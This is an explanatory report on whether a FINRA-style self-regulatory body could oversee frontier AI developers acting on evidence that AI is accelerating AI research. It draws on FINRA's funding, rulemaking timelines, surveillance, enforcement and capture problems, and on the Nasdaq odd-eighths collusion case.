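# Self-Regulatory Organizations and Frontier AI: What FINRA and NERC Show About Acting on Evidence of Accelerating Progress

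## What a self-regulatory organization is, and why AI acceleration raises the question

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for an industry under a government agency's supervision. Its members, the firms bound by the rules, usually fund it. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability rules for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises its US work. In 2026 several people proposed a similar body for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) traces the idea from his April proposal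 to a framework Google published in June.

One reason to take the idea seriously is that the developers best placed to see AI progress accelerating can each bind only themselves. If AI has begun to speed up AI research, staff at the frontier developers will notice first, because the signs appear in code repositories, compute budgets and the test scores of models that nobody outside has used. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public benchmarks show a lot about what a model can do but cannot show how far it is speeding up AI development. A developer that responds to these signs alone may put itself at a disadvantage. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay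 for its next round of computing power.

A legislature can bind every developer in its territory, but it sees signs of accelerating AI progress late or not at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, lists the most informative data on AI's role in AI research (productivity metrics, logs of code changes, analyses of the research pipeline) and notes that the labs own all of it. The law professor Kevin Frazier, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting frontier risks or judging the labs' own safeguards. California law requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but these descriptions are much less informative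 than the underlying data.

### Acceleration evidence

Acceleration evidence is any measurement or observation suggesting that AI is speeding up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes fourteen measures of automation and its effects, including staff surveys and the share of research spending that goes to compute, and finds limitations in all of them.

Internal productivity data are the easiest kind to collect. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. The company said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because counting lines ignores quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, used the figure to estimate the effect on research as a whole. Kwa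 assumed that each new line was as good as the older ones, applied standard economic models, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

Asking researchers how much AI increases their output does not settle the question. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had without any AI, and the company again expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report and concluded that the answers gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing, and past research showing that people calibrate such estimates badly. Researchers may also underestimate the effect, because, as Chan and colleagues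 point out, people who have grown used to their tools may stop noticing the help.

Experiment throughput, meaning how quickly a lab can run and improve its tests, looks more objective. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring method in advance, and it says Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals. That gap makes throughput hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues describe a lab that has automated nearly everything except one human task, such as setting research direction, so its metrics would show heavy automation without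 matching acceleration. If AI then took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

The results of unreleased models may give the earliest warning of acceleration. If each internal model beats the previous one by more than the old trend predicts, progress has sped up. The cause is harder to identify, because better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all produce the same gain, and AI doing research may account for only some of it. The estimated size of the speedup also depends on how analysts interpret the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's autumn 2026 estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace for this reason.

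None of these measures necessarily shows that progress is accelerating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cautions that automating more of the work may simply be what it now takes to keep progress at its current rate. But waiting for clearer numbers is also risky, because many of the fourteen measures record automation that has already happened, and by the time they look alarming there may be little time left to respond.

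Outsiders also cannot assume that the figures a company releases are a fair sample. Developers have reason to play up AI's contribution when they are recruiting or raising money, and to play it down if they fear government intervention. They can publish staff surveys at little commercial risk because rivals learn almost nothing from subjective answers. A breakdown of how a lab uses its compute would be far more revealing, so the more useful figures tend to stay private. Even an evaluator with inside access may have to omit its best evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. An evaluator with access may also disagree with the company, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did about whether Anthropic's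 models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, with independent third parties to corroborate the figures. This would give people outside the AI companies access to the data, but it leaves open who would act on the data while it was still ambiguous, and with what power.

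### The working parts of an SRO

An SRO combines legal power with closeness to the industry. FINRA shows the parts most clearly.

Federal law requires all broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to them. As the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* points out, a firm that loses its FINRA membership may no longer do business. Members also fund FINRA. According to Thomas, its $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's and comes entirely from industry fees.

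FINRA writes the rules for its members' conduct, subject to the SEC's approval. Its staff examine firms, investigate suspected violations and bring disciplinary cases, which can end in fines, restitution, suspension or a permanent bar. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also has backstop authority, meaning it can make rules or punish firms itself if FINRA does not. The Cato Institute dates much of that power to 1975, when Congress responded to gaps in the SROs' performance by letting the SEC alter their rules, issue its own requirements and enforce federal law directly.

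In 1933, after the stock market crash had badly damaged their reputation, securities dealers who traded outside the exchanges formed a voluntary committee to publish best practices. After a few years of this, both the SEC and the leaders of the trade were convinced that an association needed official legal status to regulate effectively, according to the SEC's 2004 review of the whole system, *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*. Congress granted that status in 1938.

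*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, uses the term SRO more loosely, for private organizations that enforce a rulebook through membership, certification and access to markets. It treats a federal statute as a possible later step. The narrower sense, which requires a supervising agency from the start, makes it easier to distinguish an SRO from similar organizations.

| Type of body | Whom it binds | Who pays | Power over rules | Power to punish |
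|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Firms that choose to join | Members | Writes voluntary commitments | Expulsion at most |
| Voluntary standards body | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts the standard | Usually participants and users | Writes technical standards | None of its own, beyond withdrawing any certificate it issues |
| Private auditor | Its client, by contract | Usually the client | Tests against agreed criteria | Can withhold approval or report a failure |
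| Government agency | Every firm the statute covers | Mostly taxpayers, sometimes industry fees | Writes binding regulations | Fines and orders, subject to the courts |
| SRO | Every firm that must join in order to operate | Members | Writes binding rules, subject to agency approval | Fines, suspensions and bars, subject to agency and court review |

Government regulation and industry self-regulation overlap in practice. The EU's AI Act is direct government regulation, yet it leaves much of the technical standard-setting to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers coordinate on managing risk, included every major frontier lab except xAI in April 2026, and Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO". It lacks a statute, compulsory membership and government oversight. Without these, it cannot stop a developer from leaving,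 and its members have to be careful about what they agree to, because competitors who jointly decide to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

Compulsory membership and industry funding also create the model's central weakness, which is capture. A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it regulates, or the strongest of them, rather than the public. This can happen without bribery. The SEC described how it can arise when members dominate the funding, control the governing board, or influence the staff who are supposed to investigate them. Capture can be hard to spot from outside because it can consist of failing to write rules or bring cases. The danger grows as the membership shrinks. At one small stock exchange, the NSX, a single member accounted for about 47% of transaction charges in 2003. Thomas estimates that an AI body might have only a dozen members, while FINRA has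 more than 3,000.

### The standard arguments

Supporters of SROs first cite expertise. In finance, Congress wanted people who understood complicated trading practices to help write and enforce the rules. In AI, Thomas argues, much of what a regulator needs to know about training methods and safety tests is either proprietary or in the heads of the people who do the work. An industry-funded body could hire such people at market wages, which government pay scales do not allow, and would not depend on Congress for its annual budget. It could also move faster than a legislature or a court. At FINRA, minor rule changes take effect on publication, and larger ones often take a few months. Cost was a major concern in 1938, when Congress expected direct regulation to require a much larger SEC with many more branch offices. SROs can also set standards of conduct above the legal minimum. For AI, the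 most important argument may be that if every frontier developer must follow the same rule, none loses ground by following it. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to fight agency rules in court, which is another reason to look beyond agencies.

Critics' first objection is that the firms an SRO regulates can capture it. A major study that the SEC sponsored between 1961 and 1963 concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect member firms, and that their regulatory work falters without vigilant oversight. A second complaint is that rules shaped by established firms keep newcomers out. The Heritage Foundation says FINRA's rules played a key part in the decline of small broker-dealers, and Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, warns against an AI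 system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. Steele would accept an SRO as one part of AI regulation, but not as the whole. A third complaint is weak accountability. Heritage describes FINRA as neither a true self-regulatory organization nor a government agency, and wants Congress and the SEC to watch it more closely. Critics also object that FINRA is too opaque, that it has a conflict of interest in spending the fines it collects, and that people under investigation lack protections like those of the Fifth Amendment. Closer supervision is the usual remedy, but it can gradually move authority from the private body to the agency, which the Cato Institute calls the "federalization of self-regulation". An SRO that must wait for its agency at every step loses much of the speed that was supposed to justify it.

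## FINRA: how brokers are policed by a body they fund

The Maloney Act of 1938 gave the securities dealers' association its official status, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under it the following year. Congress meant the SEC to stay in the background. The Cato Institute quotes William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, who compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. A 1975 law strengthened the SEC's backstop authority and gave it a say over many more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions. Membership became compulsory for most brokers only in 1983 (Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). Until then, a firm could stay out of the NASD and have the SEC supervise it directly. In 2007 the NASD merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms to form FINRA.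 The arrangement people now want to copy for AI took 45 years to acquire both a strong supervising agency and compulsory membership.

### Money, staff and board

At the end of 2025 FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people with a staff of about 3,700, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Its staff had fallen from about 4,200 a year earlier, mostly because of a voluntary buyout and a reorganization. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) puts operating expenses for 2026 at $1.22 billion, about 10% below the 2025 budget.

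Roughly two thirds of FINRA's revenue comes from regulatory fees, which rise with a firm's gross revenue, trading volume and number of brokers. Another quarter comes from charges for services such as registration and qualification exams. FINRA's income therefore grows with the industry and can exceed what it expected. In 2024 the board unanimously approved fee increases for 2025 to 2029, which it then had to file with the SEC (FINRA, 2024). Trading volumes were higher than expected, and the board returned $150 million to member firms.

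FINRA was cutting staff at about the same time. It describes the cuts as an efficiency gain, and its accounts cannot show whether supervision suffered. It could have spent the surplus on more examiners, but it chose to give a rebate to the firms it examines. Member control can't fully explain that choice, because public governors outnumber industry governors on the board.

Fines brought in $77.6 million in 2025, about 4% of net revenues and much less than fees. The conflict of interest that critics see in FINRA's use of fines looks weak. FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines and ignores them when it sets pay. Only the board or its finance committee can release the money, for listed purposes such as investor education and new technology. FINRA also has about $2.3 billion in reserves, which originally came from selling the Nasdaq stock market. A new regulator for a dozen AI companies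 would have no such reserves, so its budget would suffer immediately if a large member withheld its fees.

Under the current bylaws, the board has 16 to 25 governors, including the chief executive. The member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for large and small firms. FINRA (2026) reported in July that the firms had reelected Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial. Curtis also chairs the board, so an executive of a firm FINRA regulates leads a board with a majority of public governors.

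### How long a rule takes

FINRA's staff draft a rule, usually ask for comments, and take it to the board's Regulatory Policy Committee and often to the full board. FINRA then files it with the SEC under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act.

The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets the timetable from there. Within 45 days after the Federal Register publishes the proposal, the SEC must approve it, reject it, or open proceedings to decide whether to reject it. The SEC normally can't approve it before day 30. It can take another 45 days if it publishes its reasons or FINRA agrees. If it opens proceedings, it has until 180 days after publication to decide, and it can extend that to 240 days on the same terms.

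If the SEC misses its final deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can't gain much time by delaying publication either. It has 15 days after FINRA posts its notice online to send the proposal to the Federal Register, and if it doesn't, the deadline is counted from the date of the posting. Congress rewrote this procedure in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, as the SEC's *Rules of Practice* (2011) explain. The SEC must approve any rule that is consistent with the securities laws, even if it would have written the rule differently.

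Rule 3290, which covers brokers' outside work, shows how this works in practice. The old rules required brokers to tell their firm about almost any paid outside activity, while the new one covers only activity related to investing. *SEC warns new outside activity rule isn't a free-for-all* (Shaw, 2026) gives driving for Uber and bartending as examples of jobs that firms will no longer have to monitor. FINRA argued that firms could then concentrate on riskier activities. The dates come mainly from a law firm's advisory, Armstrong Teasdale's *FINRA Proposes to Update Outside Business Activities Disclosure Requirements* (2025), and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026).

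| Date | Step | Day on the SEC's clock |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | FINRA asks for comments on a draft | – |
| July 2025 | Regulatory Policy Committee approves a revised version | – |
| 22 January 2026 | FINRA files the rule with the SEC | – |
| 3 February 2026 | Federal Register publishes it | 0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Comment period closes | 21 |
| 13 March 2026 | FINRA agrees to a later first deadline | 38 |
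| 1 May 2026 | FINRA amends the rule and the SEC opens proceedings | 87 |
| 24 July 2026 | FINRA extends the final deadline to 1 October | 171 |
| By 17 September 2026 | Shaw reports on the adopted rule | 226 or earlier |

The whole process took about 18 months, and more than half of that passed before FINRA filed with the SEC, a stage for which Section 19(b) sets no time limit. After the filing, the SEC used most of the time available. The extension in FINRA's *Form 19b-4* (2026) moved the deadline to day 240. FINRA had asked for comments on an earlier version of Rule 3290 in 2018 but never filed it with the SEC, so eight years separate the first draft from the final rule.

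The delay is hard to blame on industry resistance. SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers, supported the change in its *Proposed Rule Change to Adopt FINRA Rule 3290* (2026). PIABA (2026), a bar association for investors' lawyers, wrote in June that its main objections remained unresolved. Of the 2,029 comment letters the SEC received, FINRA (2026) counted only 90 that were individually written, and the rest were copies of four form letters.

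Some rule changes take less time. In early March 2026, the committee was due to consider a small change to how firms approve bulk orders from investment advisers, according to FINRA's *Upcoming March Meeting* (2026). The SEC had approved the change by 9 September, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026), but FINRA had not yet announced an effective date. Thomas's estimate that larger changes often take a few months fits this rule much better than it fits Rule 3290.

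Claude's large gains on Anthropic's code-speedup test took eleven months, and FINRA and the SEC were working on the rule about side jobs for that entire period. An AI body that had to use the ordinary section 19(b) process for each new safeguard would often be regulating models that developers had already replaced.

FINRA can avoid the wait in three ways. Changes to fees take effect as soon as FINRA files them. In May 2026 it used this route to charge firms about $39 million for the past costs of a trading database, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Makes Brokers Pay for Old Audit Trail Costs* (2026). Purely administrative changes and new interpretations of existing rules can also take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. In an emergency, a rule can take effect before FINRA files it if the SEC considers this necessary to protect investors, orderly markets, or customers'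 securities and funds.

The interpretive route is probably the most useful for AI. If a self-regulatory body already had an approved rule requiring developers to strengthen their safeguards as AI took over more of their research, it could issue a new interpretation when the evidence changed and enforce it that day. It could not use the emergency route on its own, because the supervising agency makes that decision. How quickly it could respond would depend heavily on how broadly it had written its rules.

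### What FINRA can see

FINRA can monitor its members' trading without relying on what they choose to publish. On an average day in 2025 it processed 884.9 billion market events, such as orders, quotes and trades, looking for manipulation and other misconduct across 35 stock and options exchanges. Most exchanges hire FINRA to do this work, so it can spot a scheme split between several markets. Much of the data comes from the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of activity in US-listed stocks and options. SEC rules require brokers and exchanges to report to the audit trail, which a FINRA subsidiary runs.

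FINRA collects information about individual brokers through standard forms. A firm has to file one when it hires a broker and another when it lets the broker go, and the second must give the reason for a dismissal. In 2025, FINRA processed 1.65 million of these filings and amendments. It also assessed about 15,000 complaints from investors.

FINRA can also demand whatever else it needs under its Rule 8210, which obliges member firms and their staff to hand over documents, open their books and testify under oath in an investigation. FINRA is a private body and cannot issue subpoenas, so its power to compel answers comes from membership. A broker who refuses to answer can lose the right to work in the industry. In March 2026 the board approved a plan to deliver these requests to firms through FINRA's online compliance system (FINRA, *Board of Governors March Meeting*, 2026).

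This may be the part of the model most worth copying for evidence of acceleration. An AI body with an equivalent of Rule 8210 could demand the compute breakdowns and code logs that developers now keep private. An equivalent of the audit trail would go further, because every developer would send the body the same data in the same format, and the body would not need to know in advance what to ask for. But agreeing on that format could take years. The SEC ordered the audit trail in 2012, two years after the "flash crash", when regulators struggled to reconstruct a single afternoon's trading, and brokers started reporting to it in 2020.

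Rule 8210 is also limited to members and the people who work for them. It does not cover an affiliated bank, an overseas parent company or a customer. Frontier developers depend on outside cloud providers and chip suppliers, so an AI body with the same limit could ask a developer how much computing power it had used but could not check the answer with the supplier.

### From an investigation to a federal court

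A disciplinary case can start with a surveillance alert, a complaint, a firm's own report or a routine examination. FINRA conducted 970 risk-based examinations of firms in 2025, enough to cover about 30% of firms if none was examined twice. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns.

If the staff find a violation, they can offer a settlement, and most cases end that way. If a case doesn't settle, the enforcement department files a complaint. A panel hears it, led by a professional hearing officer and normally including two people with industry experience. Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee of industry and non-industry members that also maintains FINRA's guidelines on penalties. After that, the respondent can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

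John Saad's case went through all of these stages, some more than once. In 2006 Saad worked in Atlanta for a brokerage owned by the insurer Penn Mutual. He claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken and a phone he had bought for someone else. The firm dismissed him, and the regulator investigated. A FINRA hearing panel barred him from the industry in 2008, the National Adjudicatory Council upheld the bar in 2009, and the SEC upheld it in 2010.

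The appeals court then sent the case back twice. In *Saad v. SEC* (2013) it held that the SEC had ignored possible mitigating factors, including that Saad's firm had fired him before regulators became involved. In 2017 it asked the SEC to consider whether a recent Supreme Court decision made a permanent bar an impermissible punishment. The SEC stood by the bar both times, and the court upheld it in 2020, fourteen years after the false expense claims.

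Most cases end far sooner, and a long appeal does not necessarily leave the public exposed, because a bar confirmed by the National Adjudicatory Council normally applies during the SEC's review unless the SEC suspends it. But Saad's case was about a few false receipts. A frontier developer accused of ignoring signs of acceleration would have far more to argue about, including what the evidence meant, and far more money to spend on lawyers.

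FINRA uses its heaviest penalties mainly on individuals. In 2025 it barred 187 people and suspended 235, but it suspended four firms and expelled one. It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers and referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. FINRA can usually expel a small brokerage without much effect on the wider market. An AI body would have only a few members, each with many customers, and expelling one would be so drastic that members might not believe the threat.

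FINRA handles some problems without bringing a case. In 2025 it sent firms about 240,000 report cards comparing them with their peers. It has also expanded a program that alerts firms to possible problems so that they can fix them informally, and seven in ten firms received at least one alert that year. This approach is quick and inexpensive, and it suits ambiguous evidence because FINRA does not have to prove a violation first. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm has fixed the problem or persuaded FINRA to drop it.

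### Repeat offenders

The best-known study of misconduct in the industry, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019), used records that FINRA makes public to follow about 1.2 million US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Of these advisers, 7% had a record of misconduct, which the study defined to include criminal convictions, regulatory penalties, and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. About a third of those advisers were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

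About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. FINRA had the data to see this pattern and the power to bar the worst offenders, so the findings count against it. They don't show that a government agency would have done better, because the study didn't compare these advisers with brokers under a different kind of regulator. The study also counts settled complaints as misconduct, and firms sometimes settle weak complaints to avoid the cost of fighting them.

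FINRA's own economists reached a similar conclusion. In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* (2015), Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin used past records to predict which brokers would harm investors. The riskiest fifth accounted for more than 55% of the harm. FINRA later adopted a rule under which it can require firms with far more misconduct on record than their peers to set money aside in a restricted account. The rule did not take effect until January 2022, more than six years after the study. This is the closest FINRA's history comes to the situation an AI body would face, because the statistical evidence came from its own staff, no single scandal forced it to act, and the remedy would cost some members money.

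The public record also has gaps, because brokers can ask arbitrators to remove a complaint. *Deleting Misconduct* (Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had complaints removed were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later. Some of the deleted complaints had therefore been useful warnings. FINRA tightened the removal procedure in 2023.

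Better evidence on whether the choice of regulator matters comes from investment advisers, whom FINRA does not regulate. The Dodd-Frank Act moved mid-sized advisers from SEC supervision to the states. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar, 2019) compared them with advisers who stayed with the SEC. Complaints against the advisers who moved rose by 30 to 40% relative to the usual rate, and they rose more in states where the regulator had fewer resources. The study compared only government regulators, so it can't settle the argument over SROs. But it does suggest that a well-staffed regulator prevents some harm, which supports the case for industry funding as long as the regulator spends the money on supervision.

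### Stanford and Madoff

Two huge frauds involving firms that FINRA examined came to light, one in December 2008 and one in February 2009. FINRA's board appointed a special committee to find out what had gone wrong, and the committee reported in September 2009.

Allen Stanford's brokerage in Texas sold certificates of deposit issued by Stanford's own bank in Antigua, in a Ponzi scheme worth about $7 billion. The committee found that between 2003 and 2005 FINRA (then still the NASD) received credible warnings from at least five sources that the certificates might be fraudulent. The staff did not follow them up properly, partly because they doubted whether the certificates were securities and so whether the NASD had authority over them. But the brokerage was an NASD member, so the NASD could have examined how it was selling the certificates.

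Bernard Madoff ran a brokerage that FINRA examined regularly, but he committed his fraud in his investment advisory business, which was outside FINRA's jurisdiction. The committee still concluded that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. Madoff was also an insider who had served on the NASD's board and chaired Nasdaq. The committee recommended a dedicated fraud unit and better ways of passing serious concerns up to senior staff, and FINRA set up the unit within weeks.

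The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never competently investigated them. In Stanford's case, SEC examiners in Fort Worth suspected a Ponzi scheme as early as 1997. They repeated the warning after three more examinations, but the SEC did not sue until 2009. The two failures make it hard to argue that a government agency would have acted sooner on the same evidence. They also weaken the usual case for an SRO, because closeness to the industry and technical expertise did not help FINRA's staff when the evidence concerned matters near the limits of their authority.

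An AI body could easily run into the same problem. If its founding law covered the release of models, its staff might see signs of acceleration inside a company and conclude that models used only for internal research were not their responsibility. The law would have to settle in advance whether the body's authority extends to those models.

### Lighter rules and calls for abolition

FINRA has been reviewing its rules since April 2025 under a program called FINRA Forward. By that October, it had issued three broad requests for comment and received more than 125 written replies (FINRA, 2025). The review led to the new rule on side jobs and a higher limit on gifts, now $300 per person a year. FINRA's board also approved changes to the rules on frequent day trading in September 2025 (FINRA, 2025), and FINRA announced four more proposals in June (FINRA, 2026). In October, *Hybrid RIAs to get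 a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reported that brokers would soon be able to share targeted returns with clients under another change that the SEC had approved.

Most of these changes make life easier for member firms, so the program is weak evidence that an SRO can move quickly when its members don't want it to. The changes can still be justified, since some of the old rules wasted effort, and FINRA is also spending more on cybersecurity and fraud prevention. FINRA is reconsidering its enforcement process too. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* describes outside recommendations that could give firms more transparency and make it easier for them to earn credit for cooperating.

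Some critics want to abolish FINRA. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an argument against all the SROs that Congress has empowered, calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". On this view, they are opaque and unaccountable private bodies that exercise powers belonging to the government. A year later the Washington Examiner summarized that argument in an article that favored a FINRA-style body for AI, provided the government had the final say.

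FINRA responds in its annual report that it costs taxpayers nothing and is already accountable. The SEC examines it and oversees its budget, governance and pay, and the Government Accountability Office audits the SEC's oversight. FINRA also publishes its finances and files every fee change for public comment. This is a better answer to the charge that FINRA is unsupervised than to the charge that it is opaque, because published accounts reveal little about which cases the staff decided not to bring. Abolitionists have to explain who would do FINRA's work. The SEC would need to take on the jobs of about 3,700 people, funded by Congress or a new levy on the industry, or leave some of those jobs undone.

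The most important proposal for judging capture would let industry governors outnumber public ones on FINRA's board. FINRA asked the SEC for this change on 2 November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The board would shrink to between 13 and 20 members, with one or two more seats for industry than for the public. A 13-member board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. Industry could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. Governors could serve nine consecutive years, up from six.

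FINRA argues that the change would bring in more expertise and a wider range of firms. It also says that professional staff control enforcement decisions, that members take no part in its independent adjudication, and that the SEC would still supervise everything. The claim about adjudication seems to conflict with FINRA's own annual report, according to which representatives of member firms can serve as adjudicators in certain disciplinary matters. Even if the staff kept full control of individual cases, the board would still set the budget and approve the rules, which largely determine which cases the staff can bring.

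The public majority dates from a 1996 SEC enforcement order, which followed findings that Nasdaq dealers had unduly influenced the NASD. FINRA is asking for relief from that part of the order in a separate application. Its main reason is that the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the conflict of interest between running a market and policing the dealers who traded on it.

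## The Nasdaq price-fixing case and when members police themselves

FINRA's public-majority board traces back to a 1994 finding by two professors that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever used half of the prices available to them, which made trading more expensive for investors. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, owned Nasdaq and regulated its dealers, and by then had known about the habit for almost four years.

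### Spreads and odd eighths

A stock dealer quotes a bid, the price at which the dealer will buy, and a higher ask, the price at which the dealer will sell. The gap between them is the dealer's spread. Investors usually pay a narrower spread, called the inside spread, which is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask quoted by any dealer. Suppose one dealer quotes $20 and $20¾, and another quotes $20½ and $21¼. Each dealer's spread is 75 cents, but the inside spread is 25 cents, from $20½ to $20¾.

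In the early 1990s, dealers quoted most Nasdaq stocks in eighths of a dollar. The odd eighths are ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞, and the even eighths are whole dollars, quarters and halves. If every dealer avoids the odd eighths, the inside spread can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at the ask and immediately sold them at the bid would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

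Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, looked at 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of them, including Apple. They found that neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads could explain this, and they raised the possibility that dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that on the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more often, and average inside spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. Virtually all the dealers in Microsoft switched together, and those in Apple followed one trading day later. If the old spreads had only covered the cost of dealing, a newspaper story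 could not have nearly halved them overnight. At a meeting at the brokerage Bear Stearns on 24 May, a senior NASD executive had also urged dealers to narrow their spreads, so the press coverage may not have been the only cause.

The SEC later worked out the unwritten rule. Dealers whose own spread on a stock was 75 cents or more quoted it only in even eighths. A dealer who wanted to use odd eighths had to narrow their spread first, which made trading riskier for them. More than 80% of the domestic stocks on Nasdaq's National Market followed this pattern.

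Dealers cared about each other's quotes because they normally filled their customers' orders themselves at the inside price, even when another dealer was quoting it. A dealer who narrowed the inside spread reduced everyone's profits. Traders who broke the rule got phone calls complaining about it, and some dealers refused to trade with them. On Instinet, a private trading system that small investors could not use, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. About 85% of their quotes there were better than the best price on Nasdaq.

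Not everyone accepted that dealers had colluded. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the missing prices to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer whatever price that dealer quotes. A dealer who gets the orders anyway has little reason to offer a better price. Preference trading probably explains part of the pattern, but not why traders had to telephone each other to enforce it.

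### The government's two cases

The Justice Department started investigating in the summer of 1994. It issued more than 350 formal demands for information, took more than 225 depositions and listened to about 4,500 hours of traders' phone calls, according to its *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996). The traders' firms had recorded the calls in the ordinary course of business. On 17 July 1996 the Department sued 24 firms for price fixing, including Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, and settled with them the same day.

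The firms admitted nothing and paid no fine. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 24 Major Nasdaq Securities Firms With Fixing Transaction Costs* (1996) explains that the law gave the Department no power to seek damages or penalties in such a case. The firms did agree to record and listen to 3.5% of their traders' working hours, up to 70 hours a week, for as long as five years. If a conversation broke the terms, the firm had to send the tape to the government within ten business days. Officials could also arrive unannounced and listen to calls live.

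In August 1996 the SEC published a report on the NASD itself. The report's account of what the NASD knew starts almost four years before newspapers covered the study.

| Date | What the NASD learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | Members of its Trading Committee described the pricing rule as an "ethic" and said that dealers who narrowed spreads could expect phone calls | Left the matter to a traders' trade association |
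| June 1992 | A senior executive's memo reported the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price | Opened no inquiry |
| August 1993 | Forbes described the phone calls, and the same executive told colleagues that this was true | Criticized the article as inaccurate |
| Late 1993 | Some institutional investors raised possible collusion in an NASD survey | Opened no inquiry |
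| May 1994 | Newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's study | Denied the charge and tried to discredit the study with research of its own |

The NASD could have done the analysis more easily than the academics because it held every Nasdaq dealer's quotes. Christie and Schultz had no data on individual dealers' spreads.

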